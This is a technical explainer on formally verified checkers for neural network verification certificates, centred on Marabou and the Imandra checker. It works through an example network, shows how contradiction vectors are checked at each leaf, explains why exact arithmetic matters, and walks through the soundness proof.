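# Formally verified checkers for neural network verification certificates

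## What a certificate claims and why its checker is itself verified

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to decide whether any input can make a trained network break a stated rule. The programs that do this, called verifiers, are large and sometimes give wrong answers. Some of them therefore support the answer "no input breaks this rule" with a certificate, a file of data that a much smaller program, the checker, uses to confirm the answer without repeating the search. A checker is formally verified when someone has proved, using software that inspects every step of the proof, that it never accepts a certificate for a false answer. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents such a checker for Marabou, a verifier that has been able to produce certificates since 2022. Related checkers exist in the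 proof systems CakeML, Isabelle/HOL and Lean.

### From a network to a query

A neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies an activation function to it. The most common activation function in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU is in its active phase when it returns z unchanged and in its inactive phase when it returns 0. Once the phase of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network reduces to linear equations, for which well-understood exact methods exist.

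A safety property specifies which outputs are acceptable for a region of inputs. The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They take five measurements, such as the distance and relative speed of an intruder, and return one of five advisories. One of the properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

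To check a property, a verifier tests its negation, which is that the region contains an input whose output is forbidden. The answer is SAT (for "satisfiable") if such an input exists, and UNSAT if none does and the property therefore holds. Newcomers often find this confusing because SAT means that the property fails.

Marabou represents the question as a query with four parts. Each quantity in the network has a variable, and x is the list of these variables. The tableau is a matrix A with one row per linear equation of the network, so the equations can be written as A·x = 0. The vectors l and u give the lower and upper bounds of each variable. The last part is a list of ReLU constraints, each requiring one variable to be the ReLU of another. A solution assigns a number to each variable so that the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints all hold.

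### The running example

A network with two inputs is enough to show everything a checker does. Its inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1. Two hidden neurons compute z1 = 2x1 + x2 and z2 = x2 − x1 and pass them through ReLUs to give f1 and f2, and the output is y = 2f2 − f1. Desmartin and colleagues use the same network and add one auxiliary variable per ReLU, aux = f − z, for a total of nine variables.

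| Variable | Meaning | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | first input | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | second input | 0 | 1 |
| z1 | 2x1 + x2 | 0 | 3 |
| z2 | x2 − x1 | −1 | 1 |
| f1 | ReLU(z1) | 0 | 3 |
| f2 | ReLU(z2) | 0 | 1 |
| aux1 | f1 − z1 | 0 | 3 |
| aux2 | f2 − z2 | 0 | 2 |
| y | output, 2f2 − f1 | 3/2 | 5 |

The tableau has five rows:

1. 2x1 + x2 − z1 = 0
2. −x1 + x2 − z2 = 0
3. −f1 + 2f2 − y = 0
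4. f1 − z1 − aux1 = 0
5. f2 − z2 − aux2 = 0

The third equation is the matrix row (0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 2, 0, 0, −1), with the variables in the order of the table. The list of ReLU constraints contains f1 = ReLU(z1) and f2 = ReLU(z2).

The bounds on x1, x2 and y come from the property. The other six are hidden bounds, which the verifier computes before its search by propagating the input bounds through the network. For example, 2x1 + x2 must lie in [0, 3] because both inputs lie in [0, 1]. Hidden bounds can be loose. In this network z1 is never negative, so aux1 is always 0, but its stored upper bound is 3. Loose bounds don't harm soundness, but a bound that excluded values the neuron can take would.

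The auxiliary variables let the verifier restrict a ReLU to its active phase without changing the tableau. To consider only the active phase of the second ReLU, for example, it must impose f2 = z2, which it can do by setting both bounds of aux2 to 0.

The original version of the example forbids outputs with y in [4, 5]. That query is too easy to be useful here. Since f2 is at most 1 and f1 is at least 0, row 3 alone limits y to at most 2, and the stored bounds refute the query immediately. The version here forbids y in [3/2, 5] instead, and it is still UNSAT because the maximum of y is 1. When x2 is at least x1, the output is 2(x2 − x1) − (2x1 + x2) = x2 − 4x1, which reaches its maximum of 1 at x1 = 0, x2 = 1. Otherwise, f2 is 0 and the output is at most 0.

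Linear reasoning alone cannot show this. Suppose the verifier keeps the five rows and all the bounds but ignores the two ReLU constraints, a simplification called linear relaxation. Then setting f2 = 1, aux2 = 1 and y = 2, with every other variable at 0, satisfies all five equations and every bound, although a real ReLU would output f2 = 0 when z2 = 0. To rule out this spurious solution, the verifier has to make a case split, dividing the query into two, one for each phase of the second ReLU. In the inactive case, f2 is 0 and y cannot exceed 0. In the active case, f2 equals x2 − x1 and y cannot exceed 1. Linear reasoning is now enough to show that both cases contradict y ≥ 3/2.

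### Why an UNSAT answer leaves nothing to inspect

If the example had forbidden outputs in [1/2, 5], the answer would have been SAT, and the verifier could have returned the input (0, 1) as evidence. Anyone can check this evidence by running the network once, which gives z1 = 1, z2 = 1, f1 = 1, f2 = 1 and y = 1, an output in the forbidden range. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the input or how many bugs it contains.

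For the actual query, with [3/2, 5], there is no input to run. A million random inputs with outputs below 3/2 would be some evidence of UNSAT but not a proof, because the region contains infinitely many more. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), which added certificates to Marabou, connects this difference between SAT and UNSAT to complexity theory. Deciding queries of this kind is NP-complete, and for problems in NP every "yes" has a short witness. If every "no" also had one, NP would equal coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem, and they may well not be. Evidence for UNSAT can therefore be very large. The search repeatedly divides the query, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

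Marabou's certificate is a proof tree that records that search without the trial and error. The inner nodes record the case splits, and each leaf holds a contradiction vector with one coefficient per tableau row. Multiplying the rows by these coefficients and adding the results gives an equation that cannot hold within the bounds at that leaf. The certificate represents the claim that the splits cover every case and that, in each case, the linear equations have no solution within the bounds.

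### How verifiers go wrong

The algorithms behind the main verifiers are sound on paper, but the programs that implement them can have bugs. To test for such bugs, *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and robust answers elsewhere. This produced 206 counterexamples that strong automated attacks failed to find. Since a violation provably exists in each case, any verifier that reports the property as proved has a bug.

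Three well-known verifiers have given false "verified" answers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values by its mean. Both tools relied on the library auto_LiRPA, which computed bounds as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. When it did not, the library returned unsound bounds without warning. The developers have since fixed this error. The 2023 version of Marabou declared 29 of 30 planted violations impossible across one network with tanh activations and two vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspect that the errors come from its interaction with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, but the exact cause remains unknown.

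Zhou and colleagues found no false answer from any verifier on the fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without pooling. Those are close to the networks for which Marabou can produce certificates today, and its certificates do not cover tanh. The documented bugs therefore show that mature verifiers do return wrong UNSAT answers, but not that certificates would have caught these particular ones.

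Rounding is a separate source of error. Verifiers compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits, and they repeatedly rearrange large systems of equations, so small errors can build up. An adversary can also exploit these errors. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Zombori and others, who built networks with backdoors that are undetectable to anyone who neglects numerical precision.

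The usual safeguard is to compare verifiers. If one reports SAT and another UNSAT, running the network once on the proposed input shows which is wrong, a procedure that the debugging tool *DelBugV* (2023) automates. But when every tool reports UNSAT or gives up, comparison cannot reveal an error. At the field's annual competition in 2023, Marabou reported that it had verified every instance of a vision transformer benchmark on which no participant had found a violation. The result later turned out to be unsound, again because of the way Marabou used an external solver. The competition has since added instances with planted violations, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Such tests work on any verifier, whereas a verifier must be modified before it can produce certificates. However, tests can only expose bugs, and passing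 them does not guarantee that a verifier's next answer is correct.

### Checking the answer instead of the program

The most thorough remedy would be to prove the verifier itself correct, but hardly anyone in the field considers this realistic. Desmartin and colleagues describe direct verification of a mature verifier as "close to infeasible", and Cordeiro and colleagues call it commonly intractable. These are unproven expert judgements, but the reasons for them are easy to see. A verifier like Marabou is a complex, multi-platform library that is tuned for speed and may call outside solvers. Each new heuristic would also require revising the proof.

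Developers of SMT solvers, general-purpose programs for deciding logical formulas, faced the same obstacle earlier and settled on certificates. As far as Desmartin and colleagues know, no one has verified an SMT solver in a theorem prover.

If the tree and vectors in a certificate pass the check, the result holds regardless of how the verifier chose its splits, which optimisations it applied or whether rounding errors built up in its arithmetic. The checker walks through the tree, confirms that the splits are valid, and does some multiplication and addition at each leaf, so it needs none of the verifier's search code.

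In 2022, Isac and colleagues proposed trusting the checker without verifying it. They argued that it is a short program and that its arithmetic is more stable than the verifier's because it never divides. They tested it on 113 ACAS Xu queries that Marabou had answered with UNSAT, which contained over 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 of the leaves. They passed those 77 to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which found them all to be UNSAT, so Marabou's answers were right even where its certificates were flawed.

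That result is encouraging about Marabou but gives less support to the checker, because cvc5 re-examined only the leaves that the checker had rejected. The evidence for the other leaves is that the checker accepted them, and the checker is a C++ program inside Marabou that uses floating-point numbers. The experiment was not designed to find wrong acceptances, which are the dangerous kind of error.

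A checker could in principle accept a faulty certificate, because the final test at a leaf is whether a computed number is negative. To take a deliberately extreme example, the exact value of 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ − 1/2 is 1/2, but standard double-precision arithmetic, working from left to right, loses the 1 in the first step and returns −1/2. A checker with that sum at a leaf would find a contradiction where there is none. A programming mistake, such as skipping one of the two branches of a split, could have the same effect without any rounding. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, concludes that certificates only help if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and has strong guarantees of its own. Marabou's native checker met the first condition.

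### What a soundness theorem guarantees

The second condition calls for a theorem prover, a program in which a person defines functions, states theorems about them and supplies either a proof or enough hints for the software to find one. The prover accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof is valid. Imandra, made by a company of the same name, is both a theorem prover and a programming language. Its programs use a subset of the functional language OCaml, so the code that runs is the code that the theorem is about. Someone who proved theorems about a mathematical model of the C++ checker would still have to show that the model matched the program. Imandra also computes in exact arithmetic, with numbers of unlimited size and no rounding, so it gets 1/2 for the sum above.

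In the position paper *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) reported a working checker in Imandra. They had specified its correctness but only begun to prove it. They had established some facts of linear algebra, for instance that scaling a vector scales its dot product with another, but had not yet proved the key statement, that a contradiction vector which passes the check rules out a solution. Desmartin and colleagues published a version with the finished proof at the Interactive Theorem Proving conference in Reykjavik in autumn 2025. Komendantskaya, a coauthor, describes the result as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

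The central result of that proof is the soundness theorem:

> For every query and every certificate, if the checker accepts the certificate for that query, then the query has no solution.

The theorem is strong because it covers every certificate, while a test suite covers only the ones someone thought to try. It assumes nothing about where a certificate came from, so it holds even for certificates produced by a buggy verifier or written by hand by an adversary. However, its conclusion is only about the query, so a user must still trust, among other things, that the query faithfully describes the network and the property.

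The theorem rules out false acceptance but not false rejection. A program that rejected every certificate would satisfy the theorem but be useless. A real checker may reject a sound certificate, for example because the certificate uses a kind of reasoning step that the checker does not support. Only experiments can show how often that happens. A rejection also does not mean that the network is unsafe, as the 77 leaves from 2022 illustrate. The user has to try again, perhaps by giving the failed leaf to a slower and more exact solver, as Isac and colleagues did.

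## Checking a certificate step by step

The soundness theorem is about check_tree, a recursive function that takes a query and a proof tree and returns true or false. It starts at the root, narrows the bounds of some variables at each case split, and tests the contradiction vector at each leaf against the bounds that apply there. It returns true only if every split and every leaf passes. The version that Desmartin and colleagues published is 15 lines long, excluding its helper functions.

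### The certificate as a data type

Marabou supplies the certificate as a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The file contains the query as well as the tree, so someone still has to confirm that it is the intended query. The checker rebuilds the tree as a value of the following type, given here in simplified notation:

```
tree  =  Leaf(w)                     w is a contradiction vector
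      |  Node(split, left, right)    left and right are smaller trees

split =  ReLU(z, f, aux)             the three variables of one ReLU
      |  Variable(i, k)              variable i, divided at the number k
```

This type excludes some malformed certificates. A node cannot have only one subtree, so a certificate cannot omit one phase of a ReLU. The checker computes the bounds of each subtree from the split, so a certificate cannot supply incorrect ones. In the 2023 version, a node held a list of children, each with its own split, and the checker that Desmartin and colleagues described had to confirm that these splits were the two phases of one ReLU.

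The type does not guarantee that the vectors and lists have the right length, so the current checker wraps check_tree in a function that also confirms that the dimensions match. In the 2023 code, the function that adds up the terms at a leaf returned the partial sum if one list ended before the others. If the missing terms were positive, the partial sum could be negative when the full sum was not, and the checker would find a contradiction that did not exist.

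With A for the tableau, u and l for the upper and lower bounds, and C for the list of ReLU constraints, the algorithm is:

```
check_tree(A, u, l, C, Leaf(w)):
    return leaf_sum(w, A, u, l) < 0

check_tree(A, u, l, C, Node(split, left, right)):
    if split is a ReLU split and is not in C:
        return false
    (uL, lL), (uR, lR) = update_bounds(u, l, split)
    return check_tree(A, uL, lL, C, left)
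       and check_tree(A, uR, lR, C, right)
```

Only the bounds change as the checker moves down the tree. Each recursive call receives its own copy of them, so an update for the left subtree cannot affect the right one. Marabou's trees can also include bounds derived with ReLU bound rules, which this basic algorithm ignores.

### Testing a split and updating the bounds

At a node with a ReLU split, the checker looks for the triple (z, f, aux) in the query's list of ReLU constraints. If it isn't there, the checker rejects the certificate.

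A forged certificate shows why this test is necessary. Suppose the query for the running example forbade outputs in [1/2, 5]. The correct answer would be SAT, because the input (0, 1) gives y = 1. A forger could still write a tree whose root splits on ReLU(z1, f2, x2), three variables that do not belong to the same ReLU. In the left subtree, the checker would set f2 to 0, so y = 2f2 − f1 could not exceed 0. In the right subtree, it would set x2 to 0, and a genuine split on the second ReLU would then lead to a contradiction in both phases. All three leaves would have valid contradiction vectors, but the violating input has f2 = 1 and x2 = 1, so it lies in neither subtree. The checker can detect the forgery only by searching the constraint list.

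Once a split has passed, the checker computes new bounds for the two subtrees:

| Split | Left subtree | Right subtree |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z, f, aux) | Inactive phase: the upper bound of z and both bounds of f become 0 | Active phase: the lower bound of z and both bounds of aux become 0 |
| Variable(i, k) | The upper bound of variable i becomes k | The lower bound of variable i becomes k |

A single-variable split needs no matching constraint, because every number is either at most k or at least k. For example, a verifier could divide the input region at x1 = 1/2 and refute each half separately. Both halves include the value 1/2, but the subtrees may overlap as long as they leave no gap.

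In a ReLU split, the inactive phase must be on the left. The checker rejects a certificate that puts the active phase first, even if all its reasoning is correct.

Earlier checkers handled the active phase by adding the equation f = z to the tableau as a new row, so the matrix grew along each path and the vectors at different leaves had different lengths. In a 2022 example by Isac and colleagues, the vector at one leaf had three entries and the vector at another had five. With the auxiliary variables, the tableau stays the same throughout the tree, so every vector in the running example has five entries.

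The checker's published code overwrites old bounds instead of keeping the tighter of the old and new values. Suppose a single-variable split has raised the lower bound of f2 to 1/2, and the certificate then splits on the second ReLU. In the inactive phase f2 must be 0, which contradicts the earlier bound, but the update replaces the 1/2 with 0, so the checker doesn't detect the contradiction. This cannot cause a false acceptance, because the two subtrees still cover every solution of the parent, but it can cause the checker to reject a certificate that it would accept if it kept the tighter bound.

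### The leaf test

At a leaf, the checker has the tableau A, the current bounds u and l, and the contradiction vector w. It first multiplies each row of the tableau by its coefficient and adds the results, which gives one coefficient per variable:

α = wᵀA

It then computes the largest value that the combined expression α·x = α1·x1 + … + αn·xn can take within the bounds. Where a coefficient is positive, the term is largest at the variable's upper bound, and where it is negative, at the lower bound. The leaf sum is therefore

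S = Σ αi·ui (over all i with αi > 0) + Σ αi·li (over all i with αi < 0)

and the checker accepts the leaf if S < 0.

A negative S proves that the equations have no solution within the bounds. If some x within the bounds satisfied A·x = 0, multiplying both sides by wᵀ would give α·x = 0. But α·x is at most S, so it can't be 0.

The 2025 checker computes the same number in a slightly different way that suits the proof better. It treats each bound as an expression that cannot be negative, such as u − x or x − l, and adds multiples of these expressions to α·x until all the variables cancel. The remaining constant equals S, and the checker tests whether it is negative.

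Conversely, if the equations have no solution within the bounds, some vector w passes the test, as long as no variable has a lower bound above its upper bound. If one does, the bounds alone are contradictory, and combining rows may not reveal the contradiction. The 2022 format had a separate kind of leaf for this case, which recorded the variable. The Imandra type has only vectors, so anyone converting such a certificate has to express the contradiction through the rows or lose it.

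### An accepted certificate

In the running example, the inputs lie in [0, 1] and the query forbids y in [3/2, 5]. The certificate has one split, on the second ReLU, and two leaves:

```
Node( ReLU(z2, f2, aux2),
      Leaf(0, 0, 1, 0, 0),
      Leaf(−1, 2, 1, 1, −2) )
```

The checker finds ReLU(z2, f2, aux2) in the list of constraints and moves on to the left subtree, the inactive phase. There it sets the upper bound of z2 and both bounds of f2 to 0. The vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) selects row 3 alone, so the combined expression is −f1 + 2f2 − y. Its largest value uses the lower bound of f1, the upper bound of f2 and the lower bound of y:

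S = −0 + 2·0 − 3/2 = −3/2

This is negative, so the leaf passes.

In the right subtree, the active phase, the checker starts again from the root's bounds and sets the lower bound of z2 and both bounds of aux2 to 0. The vector here uses all five rows:

| | x1 | x2 | z1 | z2 | f1 | f2 | aux1 | aux2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 × row 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 × row 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
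| 1 × row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 × row 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 × row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Sum (α)** | −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Bound used | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 3/2 |
| Contribution to S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3/2 |

The combined expression is −4x1 + x2 + 2aux2 − aux1 − y, and S = 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. This leaf passes too, so check_tree returns true.

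The active leaf needs the longer vector because the leaf sum treats the variables as independent. Row 3 alone would allow f2 = 1 together with f1 = 0. In the real network, when the second ReLU is active, f2 can only be 1 if x2 is 1, and then f1 is at least 1. The other four rows replace f1 and f2 by their definitions in terms of the inputs, which removes the variables that depend on each other. This leaves the bound y ≤ x2 − 4x1 from the hand calculation, plus the two auxiliary terms. The split lowers the upper bound of aux2. Without the split, that bound would still be 2, and the term 2aux2 would add 4 to the sum.

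### Rejected certificates

Suppose that someone swaps the two vectors, so that the inactive leaf holds (−1, 2, 1, 1, −2) and the active leaf holds (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). In the inactive leaf, aux2 can again be as large as 2, so

S = 1 + 2·2 − 3/2 = 7/2

In the active leaf, f2 can be as large as 1, so

S = 2·1 − 3/2 = 1/2

Neither sum is negative, so the checker rejects the certificate. The property is still true, and the certificate contains the same two vectors that the checker accepted before, but they are in the wrong places.

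A misprint in the conference slides by Desmartin and colleagues gives another example of a true property whose certificate fails the check. The slides use the original query, which forbids y in [4, 5], and give the active leaf the vector (0, 0, 1, −2, 0). The combined expression is then −3f1 + 2f2 + 2z1 + 2aux1 − y, and its largest value within the bounds is 2 + 6 + 6 − 4 = 10, so the checker would reject it. The −2 appears to be one position too far left, because (0, 0, 1, 0, −2) gives −f1 + 2z2 + 2aux2 − y, which has a maximum of 2 − 4 = −2 and passes.

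When a leaf fails, the path from the root to that leaf identifies a state of Marabou's search, such as "second ReLU active", and the bounds that applied there. The published function returns only true or false, and it skips the right subtree if the left one fails. A developer who wants a list of all failed leaves would have to modify the function to record each failure and continue checking.

The failed sum shows little about the network, only that this combination of rows does not produce a contradiction, though another might. Perhaps no vector would work because the verifier stopped splitting too early. In the running example, a certificate with a single leaf at the root would fail with any vector, because the spurious solution of the linear relaxation satisfies all the equations and bounds. The leaf may also contain a real violation.

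Another solver can settle a failed leaf quickly. In the 2022 experiment, the checker accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 queries. Most of the others had only a few failed leaves, but one had many, and Isac and colleagues suspect that it contained numerically awkward equations, such as ones with very small coefficients. cvc5 needed less than 20 seconds for each failed leaf. SMT solvers are known to perform badly on whole networks, but the splits have removed much of the difficulty by the time the search reaches a leaf. If the solver can produce a proof, the user could also replace the faulty vector in the tree with that proof. A checker would then have to support this second kind of proof, which the Imandra data type cannot represent.

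### What the checker leaves to the verifier

Marabou finds its contradictions with the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations with bounds. The algorithm repeatedly rewrites the tableau in steps called pivots. Each pivot solves one equation for a different variable and substitutes the result into the others. This requires dividing by a coefficient, which magnifies any rounding errors if the coefficient is very small.

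Every equation that the simplex algorithm derives is a combination of the original rows, so Marabou only has to record the coefficients. When an equation leads to a contradiction, its coefficients become the vector w, and the checker can reconstruct the equation from the original tableau using only multiplication and addition, without pivoting.

Marabou also derives tighter bounds during a run, often many thousands of them, and storing a separate proof for each would take too much space. Isac and colleagues keep two vectors per variable, which explain its current upper and lower bounds in terms of the bounds at that node. A contradiction arises when a variable's upper bound falls below its lower bound, and w is then the difference between the two vectors. In the active leaf of the example, Marabou could derive the upper bound y ≤ 1, while the query requires y ≥ 3/2. The leaf sum of −1/2 is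 the upper bound minus the lower bound, 1 − 3/2.

The checker also leaves the choice of which ReLU to split on to the verifier. This choice can greatly affect the size of the search, and verifiers use elaborate heuristics to make it. The checker reads the split from the certificate and confirms that it is valid. A poor choice only makes the tree larger and the check longer. The checker doesn't repair a certificate either, whether by replacing a vector that fails or by adding a split that a leaf needs.

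As a result, the amount of work is easy to predict, even though the number of leaves can be enormous. The checker visits each node at most once, and a leaf requires at most one multiplication per tableau entry and one more per variable. In the running example, that is at most 45 plus 9 multiplications per leaf.

### Why exact arithmetic matters near zero

The leaf test checks whether the sum S is less than 0, so a tiny error can change the result when S is close to 0. If the lower end of the forbidden range in the running example is 1 + ε instead of 3/2, the sum at the active leaf is −ε. For any positive ε, the property holds and the certificate should pass. At ε = 0, the sum is 0 and the certificate must fail, because the input (0, 1) produces the forbidden output y = 1. A checker that accepted S ≤ 0 would therefore be unsound.

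In double precision, 1 + 10⁻²⁰ rounds to 1. A checker using double precision would therefore compute a leaf sum of 0 for ε = 10⁻²⁰ and reject a valid certificate, which is inconvenient but safe.

Rounding can also lead to a false acceptance. Take the same network with x1 in [0.025, 1] and x2 in [0, 0.3], and forbid outputs in [0.2, 5]. The input (0.025, 0.3) gives exactly y = 0.2, so the answer is SAT. With the same certificate as before, the inactive leaf passes comfortably, and the sum at the active leaf is

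S = −4·0.025 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0

An exact checker rejects this certificate. Double-precision arithmetic gives a sum of about −2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷, because 0.025, 0.2 and 0.3 have no exact binary form, so a checker that only tested whether the sum was negative would accept a certificate for a false claim. Requiring the sum to be below a small negative threshold could prevent this. But the developers would then have to prove that the threshold's magnitude always exceeds the accumulated rounding error, and the checker would reject more valid certificates.

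Imandra's exact arithmetic, which uses the OCaml library Zarith, avoids the problem, but only if the program also reads the numbers exactly. In the last example, the error enters as soon as a program stores the decimals as floating-point numbers, so the false acceptance would recur if a file reader did this before passing them to an exact checker.

Marabou computes its vectors in floating-point arithmetic, so many of them will contain small errors. The checker reads the numbers in the file as exact fractions and tests whether they produce a contradiction. Suppose the last entry of the active leaf's vector were −2.000001 instead of −2. The variables z2 and f2 would no longer cancel completely, and z2 would keep a coefficient of 0.000001. Since z2 is at most 1, this adds at most 0.000001 to the sum, which becomes −0.499999. The leaf still passes because the slightly wrong vector is also a valid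 proof.

The margin makes this possible. If the forbidden range started at 1 + 10⁻⁹, the correct vector would give −10⁻⁹, and the same small error would push the sum above 0. The checker would then reject the leaf even though the property holds. Large bounds have a similar effect because they multiply any coefficients that don't cancel. Exact arithmetic removes the checker's own rounding errors, but it cannot correct a vector whose errors are larger than the margin.

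It is not yet known how often these differences matter in practice. In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues planned to look for certificates on which the C++ checker fails and the exact one succeeds. In their evaluation, published two years later, both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. But they chose the benchmarks because Marabou solves them quickly, not because their leaf sums are close to 0, so the agreement is little evidence about the cases where rounding is most likely to change the verdict.

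## Proving the checker sound

In the 2025 paper by Desmartin and colleagues, the soundness theorem has this form, simplified here and with T for the proof tree:

```
for all A, u, l, C, T and x:
    if   valid_proof(A, u, l, C, T)
    and  well_formed_vector(A, x)
    then x is not a solution of the query (A, u, l, C)
```

Here x is a list of values for the variables. Because the theorem holds for every x, an accepted certificate means that the query has no solution.

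### What the theorem assumes

The function valid_proof is the wrapper around check_tree. It runs the tree check together with structural checks, such as those on the dimensions of the tableau. Three conditions lie behind the short statement above:

| Condition | What enforces it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Every tableau row and both lists of bounds have one entry per variable | valid_proof, when the program runs | A list that ends early and cuts a leaf sum short |
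| Every ReLU split in the tree matches a constraint of the query | check_tree, when the program runs | A forged split whose two branches miss some solutions |
| x has one entry per variable | Nothing; the theorem assumes it | Lists that do not assign a value to each variable |

The assumption about x excludes no actual run of the network, since a list of the wrong length could not describe one. The program tests the other two conditions and rejects malformed certificates, but only if the developer calls valid_proof. A developer who calls check_tree directly has to confirm the dimensions in some other way before the theorem applies.

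The theorem does not assume that each lower bound is below its upper bound, or even that the tableau describes a neural network.

Anyone judging the result should read the definitions in the theorem statement, even if they skip the proof. Imandra confirms that the proof is valid, but it cannot confirm that the definition of a solution is the intended one. If that definition accidentally included an impossible condition, such as x1 > x1, nothing would count as a solution, and the theorem would be true even for a checker that accepted every certificate.

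On their conference slides, Desmartin and colleagues divide the proof into three main parts: a version of the Farkas lemma, which justifies the leaf test; a proof that the checker translates the query correctly into the form the lemma uses; and a proof that ReLU splits lose no solutions. An induction on the tree then combines the three parts.

### The Farkas lemma for polynomials

The Farkas lemma is a classical result about when systems of linear equations and inequalities have solutions. Isac and colleagues proved a version for Marabou by hand in 2022, in terms of the matrix A and the vectors u and l. The Imandra proof instead uses linear polynomials, each of which is a constant plus a multiple of each variable, such as 1 − x2 or 2x1 + x2 − z1. The checker stores a polynomial as a list of numbers, with the constant first. A system is a list of polynomials, each labeled as either equal to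 0 or at least 0.

The half of the lemma that the checker needs is this:

> Let p1, …, pK and q1, …, qM be linear polynomials. Suppose there are numbers c1, …, cK and nonnegative numbers d1, …, dM such that c1·p1 + … + cK·pK + d1·q1 + … + dM·qM is a negative constant. Then no x satisfies both pi(x) = 0 for every i and qj(x) ≥ 0 for every j.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some s satisfies the whole system. Then every pi(s) is 0, so the first group of terms adds up to 0. Every qj(s) and its multiplier dj are at least 0, so the second group adds up to at least 0. The total is therefore at least 0, but it is also a negative constant, so no such s exists.

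In the active leaf of the running example, the contradiction vector combines the tableau rows into −4x1 + x2 + 2aux2 − aux1 − y. The certificate supplies only this vector, and the checker works out the multipliers for the bounds itself. It adds

4·(x1 − 0) + 1·(1 − x2) + 2·(0 − aux2) + 1·(aux1 − 0) + 1·(y − 3/2)

Each bracket is at least 0 whenever the variable satisfies its bound. All the variables cancel, leaving the constant 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, which equals the leaf sum.

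The multipliers of the inequalities must not be negative. For example, x1 = 1/2 satisfies the system x1 ≥ 0 and 1 − x1 ≥ 0, but multiplying both polynomials by −1 and adding them gives −x1 − 1 + x1 = −1, a negative constant. A check that allowed negative multipliers would therefore refute a system that has solutions. Equations can have multipliers of either sign because any multiple of 0 is 0.

The full Farkas lemma also includes the converse, that every system without a solution has suitable multipliers. Desmartin and colleagues state the lemma as an equivalence, but their written proof and Imandra code show only that suitable multipliers rule out a solution. That is enough for soundness, because the checker only has to be right when it accepts a certificate and never has to find one. The converse is much harder to prove. A formalisation in Isabelle/HOL derives it from a verified simplex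 algorithm.

### Why polynomials instead of matrices

Existing formal proofs of the matrix version of the lemma rely on the large matrix libraries of Mathematical Components, a collection of formalised mathematics for another theorem prover, Rocq. Reusing that approach in Imandra would have required building comparable libraries first. Desmartin and colleagues instead followed earlier work in other provers that proved the lemma directly for systems of polynomials.

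The polynomial version needs only two operations, multiplying a polynomial by a number and adding two polynomials. Both are short recursive functions on lists, and equations and bounds fit into the same data type. The paper reports that this made the proof easier to automate in Imandra, but no matrix version was built in Imandra for comparison.

The drawback is having to translate Marabou's matrix and vectors. The function mk_system turns each tableau row into an equation, each upper bound into u − x ≥ 0, and each lower bound into x − l ≥ 0. For the running example, it produces 5 equations and 18 inequalities.

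This translation needs its own proof. If mk_system had a sign error and produced x − u ≥ 0 for an upper bound, the Farkas lemma would still hold for the resulting polynomials, but refuting them would prove nothing about the query. Desmartin and colleagues therefore prove that every solution of the tableau and bounds also satisfies the polynomial system, so if the polynomial system has no solution, neither do the tableau and bounds.

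Together with the Farkas lemma, this proves that the leaf test is sound. The test ignores the ReLU constraints, which is safe because leaving out constraints can only add solutions, so if the remaining constraints have no solution, the full set has none either.

### The hardest step

Each tableau row and each bound corresponds to exactly one polynomial, so the translation looks obviously correct on paper. Imandra proved this for the rows with little help, by induction on the number of rows. The proof for the bounds was difficult because the checker's functions treat them in two different ways.

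The function that tests whether x lies within its bounds is recursive. It compares the first entry of x with the first lower and upper bounds, removes all three from their lists and repeats the test on what is left. The function that builds the polynomials works by position. For the upper bound of aux2, which is 2 at the root, it produces the list

(2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0)

with the constant first and then one coefficient for each of the nine variables. The only nonzero coefficient is in the position of aux2.

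A proof by induction removes the first variable and applies the claim to the shorter lists. The recursive test fits this pattern, but the polynomials do not, because each remaining one still has a 0 in the place of the removed variable and all the positions have moved by one. The proof therefore needs extra lemmas to connect the two styles of definition. One lemma states that the value of a polynomial with one nonzero coefficient depends only on the variable in that position, which is obvious to a person but must be stated explicitly in the prover. Someone building a new checker could probably avoid much of this work by defining both functions recursively from the start.

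### Why a split loses no solutions

At an inner node, the checker replaces one set of bounds with two. The proof must show that this split is covering, meaning that every solution within the parent's bounds also lies within the bounds of at least one child.

A split of one variable at the number k is covering because every value is at most k or at least k, and each child's bounds differ from the parent's only in using k as that variable's upper or lower bound. The number k can lie outside the parent's bounds, which may make a child's bound looser but cannot exclude a solution.

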